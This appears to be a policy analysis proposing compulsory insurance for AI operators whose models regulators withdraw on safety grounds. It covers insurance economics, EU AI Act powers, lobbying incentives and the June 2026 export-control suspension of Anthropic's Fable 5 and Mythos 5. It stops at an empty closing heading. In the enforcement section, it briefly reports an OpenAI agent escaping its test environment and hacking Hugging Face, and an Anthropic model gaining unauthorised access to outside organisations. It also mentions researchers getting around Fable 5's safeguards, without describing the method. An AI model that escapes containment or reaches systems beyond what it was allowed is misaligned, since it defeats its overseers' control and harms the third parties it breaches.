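# Compulsory insurance for AI models withdrawn on safety grounds

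## What withdrawal insurance is and where the idea stands

Withdrawal insurance would compensate a company for its own losses when a public authority orders one of its AI models out of service on safety grounds. In a hypothetical case, an operator (the company that runs a model and earns income from it) takes in $50 million a month from a model used by banks and software firms. Testers at a regulator find that a certain style of request gets the model to write working attacks on the control systems of water plants. The operator's filters miss these requests, and retraining will take about six months. The regulator issues a withdrawal order, a binding decision that the model must leave service, in this case until the fault is fixed.

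Six months offline costs the operator $300 million in income, plus any customer refunds and contract penalties. The operator can comply, but it can also dispute the tests, sue, and press ministers to soften the order. A $5 million campaign would pay for itself on average even with a one-in-fifty chance of success, and the model may stay in use during the dispute.

The proposal is to insure operators against most of this withdrawal loss, so that less money rides on the regulator's decision. It has four parts:

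1. A company that wants a hardware licence, meaning permission to hold or use AI chips above a set quantity, must first buy insurance against its own withdrawal loss.
2. The insurer sets the premium according to the risk of the operator's models, and the operator bears the first slice of any loss itself.
3. The insurer pays only after the operator has handed back the licensed chips or placed them under the authority's control.
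4. A treaty authority, the international body that would administer licences and withdrawal orders under an AI treaty, pays what private insurers cannot or will not.

The licence makes the insurance compulsory in practice, because a company without cover gets no chips. The condition that operators return their hardware stops them from collecting the money and then running the same model, or a close copy, on the same machines. It fits a permanent withdrawal better than the six-month one above, since the operator needs chips to retrain. The alternative suits the six-month withdrawal because the chips stay where they are and the authority controls what runs on them. One drawback is that the treaty authority has a financial reason to order fewer withdrawals, because it both orders them and pays for them.

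### How insurance works

Suppose that 20 operators each face a 2% chance a year of an order that costs $300 million. (The 2% is made up, because there are far too few cases to estimate a real figure.) Each operator's expected loss, the probability multiplied by the size, is $6 million a year, but its actual loss is nothing in most years and $300 million in a bad one. If all 20 pool their risk by paying into a common fund, the fund owes $120 million a year on average, and each member swaps a small chance of a ruinous loss for a bill it can plan for.

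Pooling works best when there are many members and their losses are independent. If *n* members each face an independent chance *p* of a loss of the same size, the standard deviation of the fund's yearly payout, as a fraction of its average, is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). That is 16% with 2,000 members and 156% with 20. A 20-member fund would pay nothing in about two years out of three and $300 million or more in the remaining year. The number of companies that run the most capable models is much closer to 20 than to 2,000. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues for more AI insurance but grants that pooling does little for rare and severe losses.

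So an insurer has to charge more than the expected loss. This addition, the premium loading, covers administration, profit and the cost of the capital held for bad years. Volatile losses need a larger capital buffer, as Trout points out, and capital limits how much risk insurers can take on. With a loading of 50%, each of the 20 operators would pay $9 million a year, or $180 million in total. A single claim would exceed that total by $120 million.

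Policies rarely pay the whole loss. The deductible is the first part of the loss, which the insured bears alone, and coinsurance is the insured's share of the rest. With a deductible of $30 million and coinsurance of 10%, the operator in the example would bear $30 million plus 10% of the remaining $270 million, for a retained loss of $57 million. The insurer would pay the other $243 million.

The reason to leave $57 million with the operator is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss. A fully insured operator has less reason to test a model thoroughly before release. An operator whose model is losing customers might even earn more from a withdrawal than from keeping the model in service, so it might not be very concerned if the regulator found a safety problem.

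Adverse selection arises when low-risk operators choose not to buy cover. Suppose ten of the 20 operators are careful and face a 1% chance of an order, the other ten are careless and face a 3% chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. It charges every operator the average expected loss, which is $6 million before loading. The careful operators expect to lose only $3 million, so they have reason to drop out. If they do, the remaining operators have an expected loss of $9 million each, and the premium must rise to match. Compulsory cover keeps the careful operators in the pool, but they subsidise the careless ones until the insurer learns to charge the two groups different premiums.

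Trout notes that insurers can test live AI systems quite cheaply by attacking them, which was never possible with nuclear plants, and that even crude premiums based on company size and scale of deployment make a company pay more as it takes on more risk. Both points help only partly with withdrawal insurance, because an authority's decision triggers the policy. An insurer would have to predict how often models have serious faults and also how often the regulator finds them and chooses to act, and testing cannot reveal what the regulator will do.

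These calculations assume that orders arrive independently. But AI models share training methods and known weaknesses, so one discovery could trigger orders against many of them in the same week. If all 20 operators had to shut down at once, claims would total $6 billion before deductibles, while premiums bring in $180 million a year. Such correlated losses are the main argument for a public insurer of last resort.

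### The operator's own loss and harm to others

Most writing on AI insurance concerns liability insurance, which pays for harm to other people. If someone used a faulty model to poison a town's water and the town sued, a liability policy would cover the damages the operator owed. Withdrawal insurance would pay the operator for the income it lost because the model was withdrawn. One fault can lead to both kinds of claim. But a safety regulator hopes to order the withdrawal before anyone is harmed, and in that case the operator loses income but owes no damages.

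The liability proposals are fairly well developed. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends compulsory cover for AI developers and predicts that insurers would fund safety research, advise on preventing losses and enforce private safety codes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) would add catastrophe bonds to cover risks too extreme for ordinary insurers. Investors in these bonds lose their money if a defined disaster happens. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that the US Congress prepare a federal backstop for correlated AI losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law.

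It would be a mistake to borrow the case for liability cover wholesale. Trout (2025) sets out when insurance reduces harm in spite of moral hazard, and the answer turns on distortions that exist before anyone buys a policy. One of them is that a company may be "judgment-proof", too poor to pay for the damage it could do. Such a company ignores part of the harm it risks, and a liability premium makes it pay for some of that harm in advance. (Trout now works for a start-up in the AI insurance business, and completed the research before joining.)

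Without insurance, the operator bears the loss when a model is withdrawn. Fear of that loss gives the operator one reason to build a safe model, but it is also why the operator would fight a withdrawal order. Insurance weakens both motives, so the scheme makes sense only if it reduces resistance much more than it reduces care. The deductible, coinsurance and risk-based premium are meant to help achieve this.

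When the operator is insured, part of the loss ($243 million in the example) moves to the insurer, which then has its own reason to want the order overturned. Trout describes something similar in cyber insurance. After an incident, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's legal exposure but raised the risk of further harm. A withdrawal insurer could pay for inspections that make an order less likely, but the proposal as stated doesn't prevent it from paying for lawyers instead.

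### Who can order a withdrawal today

Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives the European Commission an explicit power to take a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks, off the market. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider limit a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Requests for mitigation measures must meet a stricter test, "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level, and must follow a formal evaluation of the model. As written, the article therefore sets a looser condition for withdrawal than for mitigation, which is a milder measure. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, nevertheless describes withdrawal as the most extreme step in a sequence of escalating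 powers.

The sequence starts with requests for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office, the Commission's department for these models, may evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists access to source code as one way to do this. Before requesting any measures, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to mitigate a systemic risk at that stage, the Commission can make its commitments binding and close the case. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office calls informal technical talks its "first tool of choice".

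Although the Commission requests a measure rather than ordering it, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. For the invented operator, with sales of $600 million a year, 3% is $18 million. If a quarter of its sales were in the EU, a six-month withdrawal there would cost it $75 million, so a single maximum fine would be cheaper than complying.

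The European Commission also has a faster route, which is an order in the full sense. Under Article 5(3) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning one that holds on a first look at the evidence. An insurer would therefore have to decide in advance whether to pay for a shutdown that a fuller investigation later finds unnecessary.

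The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the regulation with the interim measures entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. For models on the market before August 2025, PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts the start of full powers in August 2027.

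The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers. In October 2026 the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information", which implies that it had not asked either company to withdraw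 a model.

The US government reached a similar result through export controls. In June 2026 it required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and the company shut both models down for everyone, as Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* recounts. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (September 2026) lists the "AI Kill Switch Act", a bill that would create a dedicated power, as a proposal.

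### How far the idea has been developed

Searches of the web and of research papers up to December 2026 found no law, treaty draft or academic proposal that contains the whole scheme, though they may have missed one. The four-part version above was constructed for analysis, and every dollar figure attached to it is illustrative.

Parts of the idea resemble published proposals. Trout suggests that if the market fails, governments could require AI companies to carry catastrophe cover and more or less force insurers to offer it through a joint company. The CSIS backstop resembles the insurer of last resort. Both address catastrophic harm from AI, not the income an operator loses by switching a model off. On the treaty side, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would place AI chips under international supervision.

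*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) comes closest to describing a withdrawal order. It reviews recent treaty proposals and recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause the development of a model whose risks are unacceptable. Its section on incentives covers joint research, a share of AI's benefits for countries not at the forefront, and trade restrictions against states that fail to meet the standards. These give governments reasons to sign, but the company developing the model would still bear the cost of the pause.

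## Why operators lobby against withdrawals and what insurance changes

A company that has to bear the cost of a withdrawal gains by preventing it. This may not be why AI companies lobby, since they also worry about lawsuits, delays and rivals, and some of their leaders oppose regulation on principle. Most of the public record concerns proposed powers to shut models down or test them before release, so it provides little evidence of how operators respond to individual orders. There is a clearer example in aviation, where Boeing's chief executive phoned the US president in 2019 to argue against grounding the 737 MAX.

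### The shutdown clause in California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) dealt with the safety of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every variant under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to state in advance when it would use this ability.

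The clause only obliged developers to have an off switch. The power to order its use was in the enforcement section, which legislators softened over the summer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June version would have let the attorney general ask a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A July version summarised by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still named both remedies. The bill that passed in August listed only "injunctive or declaratory relief" and any other relief a court thought appropriate. A judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown under that wording.

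Anthropic (2024) had objected to deletion in a letter of 23 July because it "could destroy an asset that took enormous time and resources to create". It proposed "full securing" instead, in which the developer destroys all copies of the weights except a few in highly secure storage. This is the closest any company came, in its arguments about the bill, to openly saying that it feared a loss from withdrawal. But Anthropic included the proposal in a list of minor changes, and it asked to keep the weights, not to keep the model running. It also accepted that the state could act before any harm occurred when a catastrophe was imminent.

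Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which let the state sue over the quality of a safety plan before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, so state agencies might choose the wrong ones. It preferred to hold companies liable after a catastrophe. In a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It still saw a risk of overreach in the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before harm.

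Trade groups attacked the shutdown clause more openly. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups named "kill switches and full shutdown mandates" in the opening paragraph of their request for a veto, but their detailed argument was that the kill switch, together with rules on identifying customers, would violate privacy and drive customers away from US cloud providers. An earlier coalition letter, published by the software industry association SIIA (2024), complained that developers would have to maintain the shutdown capability until they could show that a model was safe.

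OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and Newsom (2024) vetoed it, but neither mentioned shutdowns. OpenAI wanted federal rules and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Newsom objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Some opponents had also misread the bill. As Brookings recounts, they claimed that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use, when the text at the time required "reasonable assurance".

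These letters are weak evidence about motives in either direction. A company that feared for its income would gain little by telling a governor so, and arguments about jobs and national security are more persuasive. But the bill did include liability and vague standards, which withdrawal insurance would not change.

### The executive order of June 2026

In spring 2026 the White House drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes his decision to calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models. According to *Who killed Trump's AI order?*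 (Pigman, 2026), Musk denied this, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the decision.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the 90-day window to 30 days, though some companies had wanted 14. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) called the cut a "minor win" for the industry and found the rest of the order much the same. No public document shows who shortened the window, but Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) repeats reports that lobbying was the cause.

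People involved gave several reasons for opposing the draft. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies feared a longer window would delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries for testing. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and that a later government could make it compulsory. He also thought it would slow the US in its race with China. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said Trump "just hates regulation", and an official blamed personal rivalries among technology leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the vetting.

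The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contains no power to withdraw a model, and it rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence. So the episode is evidence about delay, which resembles a temporary withdrawal in one respect, because the model earns nothing in the meantime. If the hypothetical operator earning $50 million a month had to wait 90 days instead of 30, it would receive $100 million later than planned, and might never recover it if a rival's model came out first.

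Later that month the government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without any settled procedure. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes how executives who had wanted less regulation then began to ask for formal rules. Industry representatives were also afraid to press the White House too hard, in case it retaliated with more export controls. An operator may therefore hold back from lobbying even when it has a lot of money at stake.

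### Political spending in 2025 and 2026

The industry spends much more on elections than a few letters cost, but the election spending is harder to connect to withdrawals. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), launched in August 2025 with $100 million and the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Fortune, 2025). Together with affiliated committees and nonprofits, it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and entered 2026 with $70 million in cash (NOTUS, 2026). The super PAC itself held $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, after moving $20 million to two affiliates, according to filings reviewed in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

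The tracking site Citation Needed counts $80.8 million in disclosed receipts and $37.6 million in spending for the network's super PACs, in figures from mid-October 2026 or later. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* gives the broadest total, more than $207 million in contributions from AI industry sources to federal recipients for the 2026 elections. That includes $42 million for Trump and $23.8 million for a cryptocurrency committee, so much of it may have had little to do with AI rules.

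Some of the money also supports regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours stronger safeguards, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) describes the industry's target as state rules in general. None of these totals measures opposition to shutdown powers, but they show that the industry can spend tens of millions of dollars on politics.

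### How much an operator would spend

A simple model shows how insurance could change this spending. The model is a construction for illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a regulator has found a fault and is deciding whether to order a withdrawal. The operator spends *x* on lobbying, which lowers the chance of withdrawal, *p*(*x*). Its stake, *K*, is everything it would lose if the withdrawal went ahead:

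*K* = retained loss + later premium increases + uninsured stake

The uninsured stake is what no policy covers, such as market position, share value and reputation. The operator chooses *x* to minimise its total expected cost:

*p*(*x*)*K* + *x*

The operator keeps spending until another dollar of lobbying reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so −*p*′(*x*)*K* = 1. Suppose *p*(*x*) = 0.4e^(−*x*/20), with all amounts in millions of dollars. The regulator then withdraws the model 40% of the time if nobody lobbies, and each $20 million of lobbying cuts the remaining chance by about 63%. If *K* is above 50, the best amount to spend is 20 ln(*K*/50), which lowers the chance of withdrawal to 20/*K*. Otherwise, the best amount is nothing.

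| Stake *K* ($ million) | Lobbying ($ million) | Chance of withdrawal | Total expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 2% | 80 |
| 200 | 28 | 10% | 48 |
| 50 | 0 | 40% | 20 |

Lobbying falls more slowly than an operator's stake. Insurance that removes 80% of a $1 billion stake cuts lobbying by only about half, and lobbying doesn't stop until the stake falls to $50 million.

Without insurance, the operator that would lose $300 million from a six-month withdrawal would spend $36 million on lobbying and face a 7% chance of withdrawal. With the policy described earlier, which leaves it with $57 million of the loss, it would spend less than $3 million and the chance would rise to 35%. The scheme is meant to have this effect.

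But these figures leave out uninsured losses. If the operator also expected to lose $1 billion in market position, insurance would lower its lobbying spending only from $65 million to $61 million. A leading AI company whose customers can switch to a rival within days could easily be in this position.

By the same formula, a single insurer that covered the insured $243 million would have reason to spend $32 million on lobbying. The chance of withdrawal would then be 8%, barely above the 7% without insurance. If ten insurers shared the loss, each would have about $24 million at stake and none would find it worthwhile to lobby alone, though they could still lobby through a trade association. So the scheme needs either to spread the risk widely or to bar insurers from lobbying.

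The model also assumes that operators buy influence in large amounts, while the reported lobbying of May 2026 consisted largely of phone calls. In the example, the first $1 million of lobbying lowers the chance of withdrawal by about two percentage points. If a call that took $10,000 worth of an executive's time had the same effect, it would be worth making for any operator with more than $500,000 at stake, and any realistic deductible would be larger than that.

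### The same loss motivates safety work

An operator can also avoid a withdrawal by building a model without serious faults. Preventing a fault saves it the total expected cost in the last column of the table, because it then has no need to lobby and no order to fear. As insurance lowers the stake from $1 billion to $200 million and then to $50 million, this saving falls from $80 million to $48 million and then to $20 million. Insurance therefore makes an operator less willing to spend money on safety as well as less willing to fight an order.

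The public is better off if insurance reduces how often a dangerous model stays in service. This is the chance that a model has a serious fault that the regulator finds, multiplied by the chance that the operator avoids withdrawal. (Faults that the regulator misses make matters worse, but this calculation excludes them.) When the stake falls from $1 billion to $200 million, the chance of avoiding withdrawal falls from 98% to 90%, so the public is worse off if insurance makes faults more than about 9% more common. With a stake of $50 million, the chance of avoiding withdrawal is 60%, and faults could become up to 63% more common before the public was worse off. With these numbers, a much smaller increase in carelessness would cancel the benefit of partial cover than that of nearly full cover.

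Lobbying already weakens the motive for care, which is a point in favour of insurance. If an operator with $1 billion at stake could not influence the regulator, each fault would cost it $400 million on average. Because it can lobby, each fault costs it only $80 million. Insurance therefore removes less of a safety incentive than the size of the withdrawal loss suggests.

Insurers usually deal with carelessness through experience rating, which means charging a customer more after a claim. This gives operators a reason to prevent faults, but also a reason to fight withdrawal orders. Suppose an insurer pays $243 million and recovers all of it through higher premiums over the next ten years. The payout is then in effect a loan, so, ignoring interest, the operator again has $300 million at stake and spends $36 million on lobbying. If the insurer recovers half, the operator spends about $25 million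 on lobbying. Deductibles and coinsurance work in the same way. All of them enter *K*, and an operator can reduce the expected cost of *K* through either safety work or lobbying.

### Paying according to conduct

One reply is that the payment should depend on the operator's conduct as well as the loss of its model. The policy could pay only operators that had independent audits done before release, disclosed known faults and promptly obeyed withdrawal orders, so an operator that hid a fault or kept a banned model running would not receive the money.

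A compliance condition can give the operator a strong financial reason not to fight a withdrawal order. Suppose the operator loses its cover if it campaigns against the order. If it complies, it has a 40% chance of losing $57 million, an expected loss of $23 million. If it fights, it risks the whole $300 million and its expected loss is $56 million, including the cost of lobbying, so it chooses to comply.

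The result reverses when uninsured losses exceed about $96 million. With $100 million of uninsured losses, the operator does slightly better by giving up its cover and fighting the withdrawal. It spends $42 million on lobbying, compared with $23 million under an ordinary policy without the condition. A strict penalty can therefore increase lobbying by the companies with the largest uninsured losses.

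A ban on all opposition would also be unfair, since regulators make mistakes and appeals can correct them. A better condition would require the operator to take the model offline on time but let it challenge the order in court while the model is offline. This wouldn't prevent private lobbying before the order, which an insurer could hardly detect, especially if the operator worked through a trade group.

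Audit and disclosure conditions are hard to define. Anthropic told California's legislators that it found many ambiguities the first time it applied its own safety policy to a product launch, and asked them to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. A company that struggles to interpret its own policy will probably disagree with its insurer about whether it met the conditions for a $243 million payment. An operator that expects the insurer to refuse to pay will lobby as though it had no insurance. The conditions therefore have to be few and easy to check, such as whether the operator filed a test result before release or switched the model off by the deadline.

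The other reply is to set premiums by the risk that the insurer finds before any order. The operator has already paid this premium by the time a regulator opens a case and can't get it back by lobbying, so the premium doesn't add to *K*. It still rewards safety work. Lowering the yearly chance of an order from 3% to 1% saves the insurer about $5 million a year in expected claims under the example policy, and the insurer can pass this saving on to the operator.

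A private insurer wants to predict claims, and an operator with powerful friends makes fewer of them because it can talk ministers out of withdrawals. If two models were equally dangerous, the one with the better-connected operator would get the cheaper policy. To avoid rewarding influence, insurers would have to base premiums on the faults that testers find, not on the predicted number of withdrawal orders. They would be reluctant to do this because a competitor could undercut them by offering well-connected operators a discount, so the treaty authority would probably have to set the formula.

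When a policy comes up for renewal, a past withdrawal is evidence that the operator's methods are poor, so an insurer that ignored it would charge too little. But if a withdrawal raises the next premium, an operator can save money by defeating the order. The insurer could instead base the next premium only on fresh tests of the next model. This would keep most of the penalty for carelessness while making it harder for an operator to save money by defeating an order. Defeating an order could still save money if the order itself would have prompted stricter tests.

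### Should governments compensate those who lose from policy?

Legal scholars and economists have debated for decades when a government should compensate people for losses it causes, mainly in cases where it takes land or restricts its use. Frank Michelman's *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967) compares the "settlement costs" of paying compensation with the "demoralisation costs" of refusing it. Settlement costs are the time and resources needed to work out and pay claims. Demoralisation costs include the distress of people who lose without payment, and the production that society forgoes when they and others who fear the same treatment invest less. On Michelman's test, a government should compensate when settlement costs are lower than demoralisation costs, and should abandon a measure whose net benefit is smaller than both.

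The test gives only moderate support to withdrawal insurance. Investors may avoid AI if regulators can destroy a large business without compensation, and they are likely to resent an order that seems arbitrary. But a safety regulator wants investors to avoid models that are likely to be dangerous, so part of the lost investment is a benefit. An operator whose model fails a test it knew about in advance also has a weaker complaint than a homeowner who lives in the path of a new road.

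Lawrence Blume and Daniel Rubinfeld, in *Compensation for Takings* (1984), treated compensation as a form of insurance. Landowners may be unable to buy private cover against government action, and a person whose wealth is mostly in one house can't easily bear its loss. Public compensation spreads that risk. The argument is strongest for risk-averse people whose loss is large compared with their wealth. Among AI companies, this describes a start-up with one model much better than a large technology company, which has more to spend on lobbying but needs insurance less because its shareholders own many other assets.

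Louis Kaplow went further in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), arguing against government relief for most losses from legal change. He saw little difference between the risk of a new law and the risk of a new competitor, and thought businesses should consider both before they invest. A company planning a model with a 10% chance of a $300 million withdrawal should count the expected loss of $30 million as part of the model's cost. If the government promises full compensation for free, the company ignores this cost and may build a model that isn't worth the risk. Kaplow preferred to leave protection to private insurance and diversification, and doubted that governments would handle moral hazard better than insurers.

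Kaplow's argument applies strongly to free compensation but less to compulsory insurance with accurate premiums, because under that insurance the operator pays the $30 million in advance. The argument becomes strong again if the public insurer of last resort charges too little for its share of the risk.

Unlike these arguments, Michael Trebilcock's *Dealing with Losers* (2014) is mainly about lobbying, and it comes closest to the reasoning behind withdrawal insurance. Trebilcock observed that reforms that would benefit society often fail because the people who would lose organise to block them. Governments can reduce this opposition by paying the losers, exempting existing activities or introducing the change slowly. This can be sensible even when the losers have no moral claim to compensation. But paying opponents may encourage others to threaten opposition. This risk is greater for withdrawals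 than for a single reform because the same few companies will face the regulator repeatedly.

To win an operator over, the arrangement must also leave it no worse off than fighting withdrawals would. In the lobbying model, a fair premium seems to fail this test. Without insurance, the operator with $300 million at stake expects to pay $56 million per case, including $36 million for lobbying. With the example policy, it expects to pay only $23 million itself, but withdrawals become much more common. Even if the insurer does no lobbying, it pays out an average of $85 million per case and has to recover this through premiums. This raises the operator's total cost to $108 million, so it would do better to lobby against compulsory insurance. The treaty authority could remove that incentive with a subsidy of about $52 million per case, but operators would then no longer pay the full cost of their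 risks, which was Kaplow's objection to relief.

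## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two new models for everyone. This is the closest case so far to a safety withdrawal of a leading AI model. It also gives direct evidence, though from only one company, of how an operator behaves when an order applies to a product already in use.

### From release to return

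Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to fewer customers. The forecasting company FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives the launch price as $50 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes), twice that of Anthropic's Opus models.

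The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. It took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for all users and kept its older ones, including Opus 4.8, in service. The government was concerned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity.

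On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a select group of large American companies and agencies, Chatham House reports. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also added a filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, FutureSearch notes. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first to US organisations, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

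### Export control as a withdrawal power

The government never published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis, and FutureSearch identifies the order as an "is informed" letter under that Act. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. It has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. US export law can also treat access by a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States.

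Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Both models went offline the same day, and the order required no public finding of fault. But it did not bar Americans from using either model, and it worked as a full withdrawal only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. If operators learn to verify nationality, a similar order will leave a dangerous model available to Americans.

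Anthropic had few legal options. The Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on court review of federal agencies, though a company can still argue that a decision is unconstitutional. The department's regulations generally let a company appeal to a senior official, but the decision stays in force during the appeal unless that official suspends it. The Act does not provide compensation for lost income. Published accounts of the June dispute describe negotiations but mention no lawsuit over the order or payment to Anthropic.

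A lawsuit against the June order would probably have been too slow in any case. In February, the Department of War (the Pentagon) designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and that Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case. At that pace, a ruling would have come months after the models were available again.

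### How Anthropic and the government argued

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it. It said in a statement on 12 June that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It had reviewed a demonstration and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Government bodies, outside firms and its own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow weakness, no leading developer could release anything new.

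Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A withdrawal order under a treaty might meet that standard, so the company's resistance in June doesn't show that it would resist every order.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the following weekend to argue against the control. In the previous section's model, this is among the least expensive forms of lobbying, like a phone call or a meeting, and is worth doing for almost any stake. It also shows why lobbying is hard to define. The engineers who argue against an order may also have to agree on a fix with the regulator, and a policy that punished Anthropic for sending them would have delayed the repair.

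The government explained itself much less. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the weakness and that the issue was "easily resolved", according to FutureSearch. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Officials had a plausible reason to say little, because a detailed account of the weakness would have helped anyone who wanted to exploit it. But without one, outsiders could not judge whether Anthropic was right to call the finding minor.

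The new filter gives some support to each side. Anthropic could evidently reduce the problem, as Sacks said, but doing so took more than two weeks, which suggests that either the engineering or the negotiation was harder than he implied. An insurer would care a great deal about this dispute, because paying the claim of an operator that refused an easy repair would reward carelessness.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Just Security pointed to the Pentagon's designation in February and to the lack of any explanation for singling out Anthropic. Two days after the order, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, posted that every passing day proved it right to have expelled the company. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government soon asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners too. This makes a grudge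 against one company a less likely explanation, although OpenAI received a request about a new release, while Anthropic received an order against a model already in use. Another possible motive appears in a Semafor report, cited by FutureSearch, of suspicions that Chinese laboratories were training their own systems on the model's answers. That would explain why the order was based on nationality.

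### What the suspension cost

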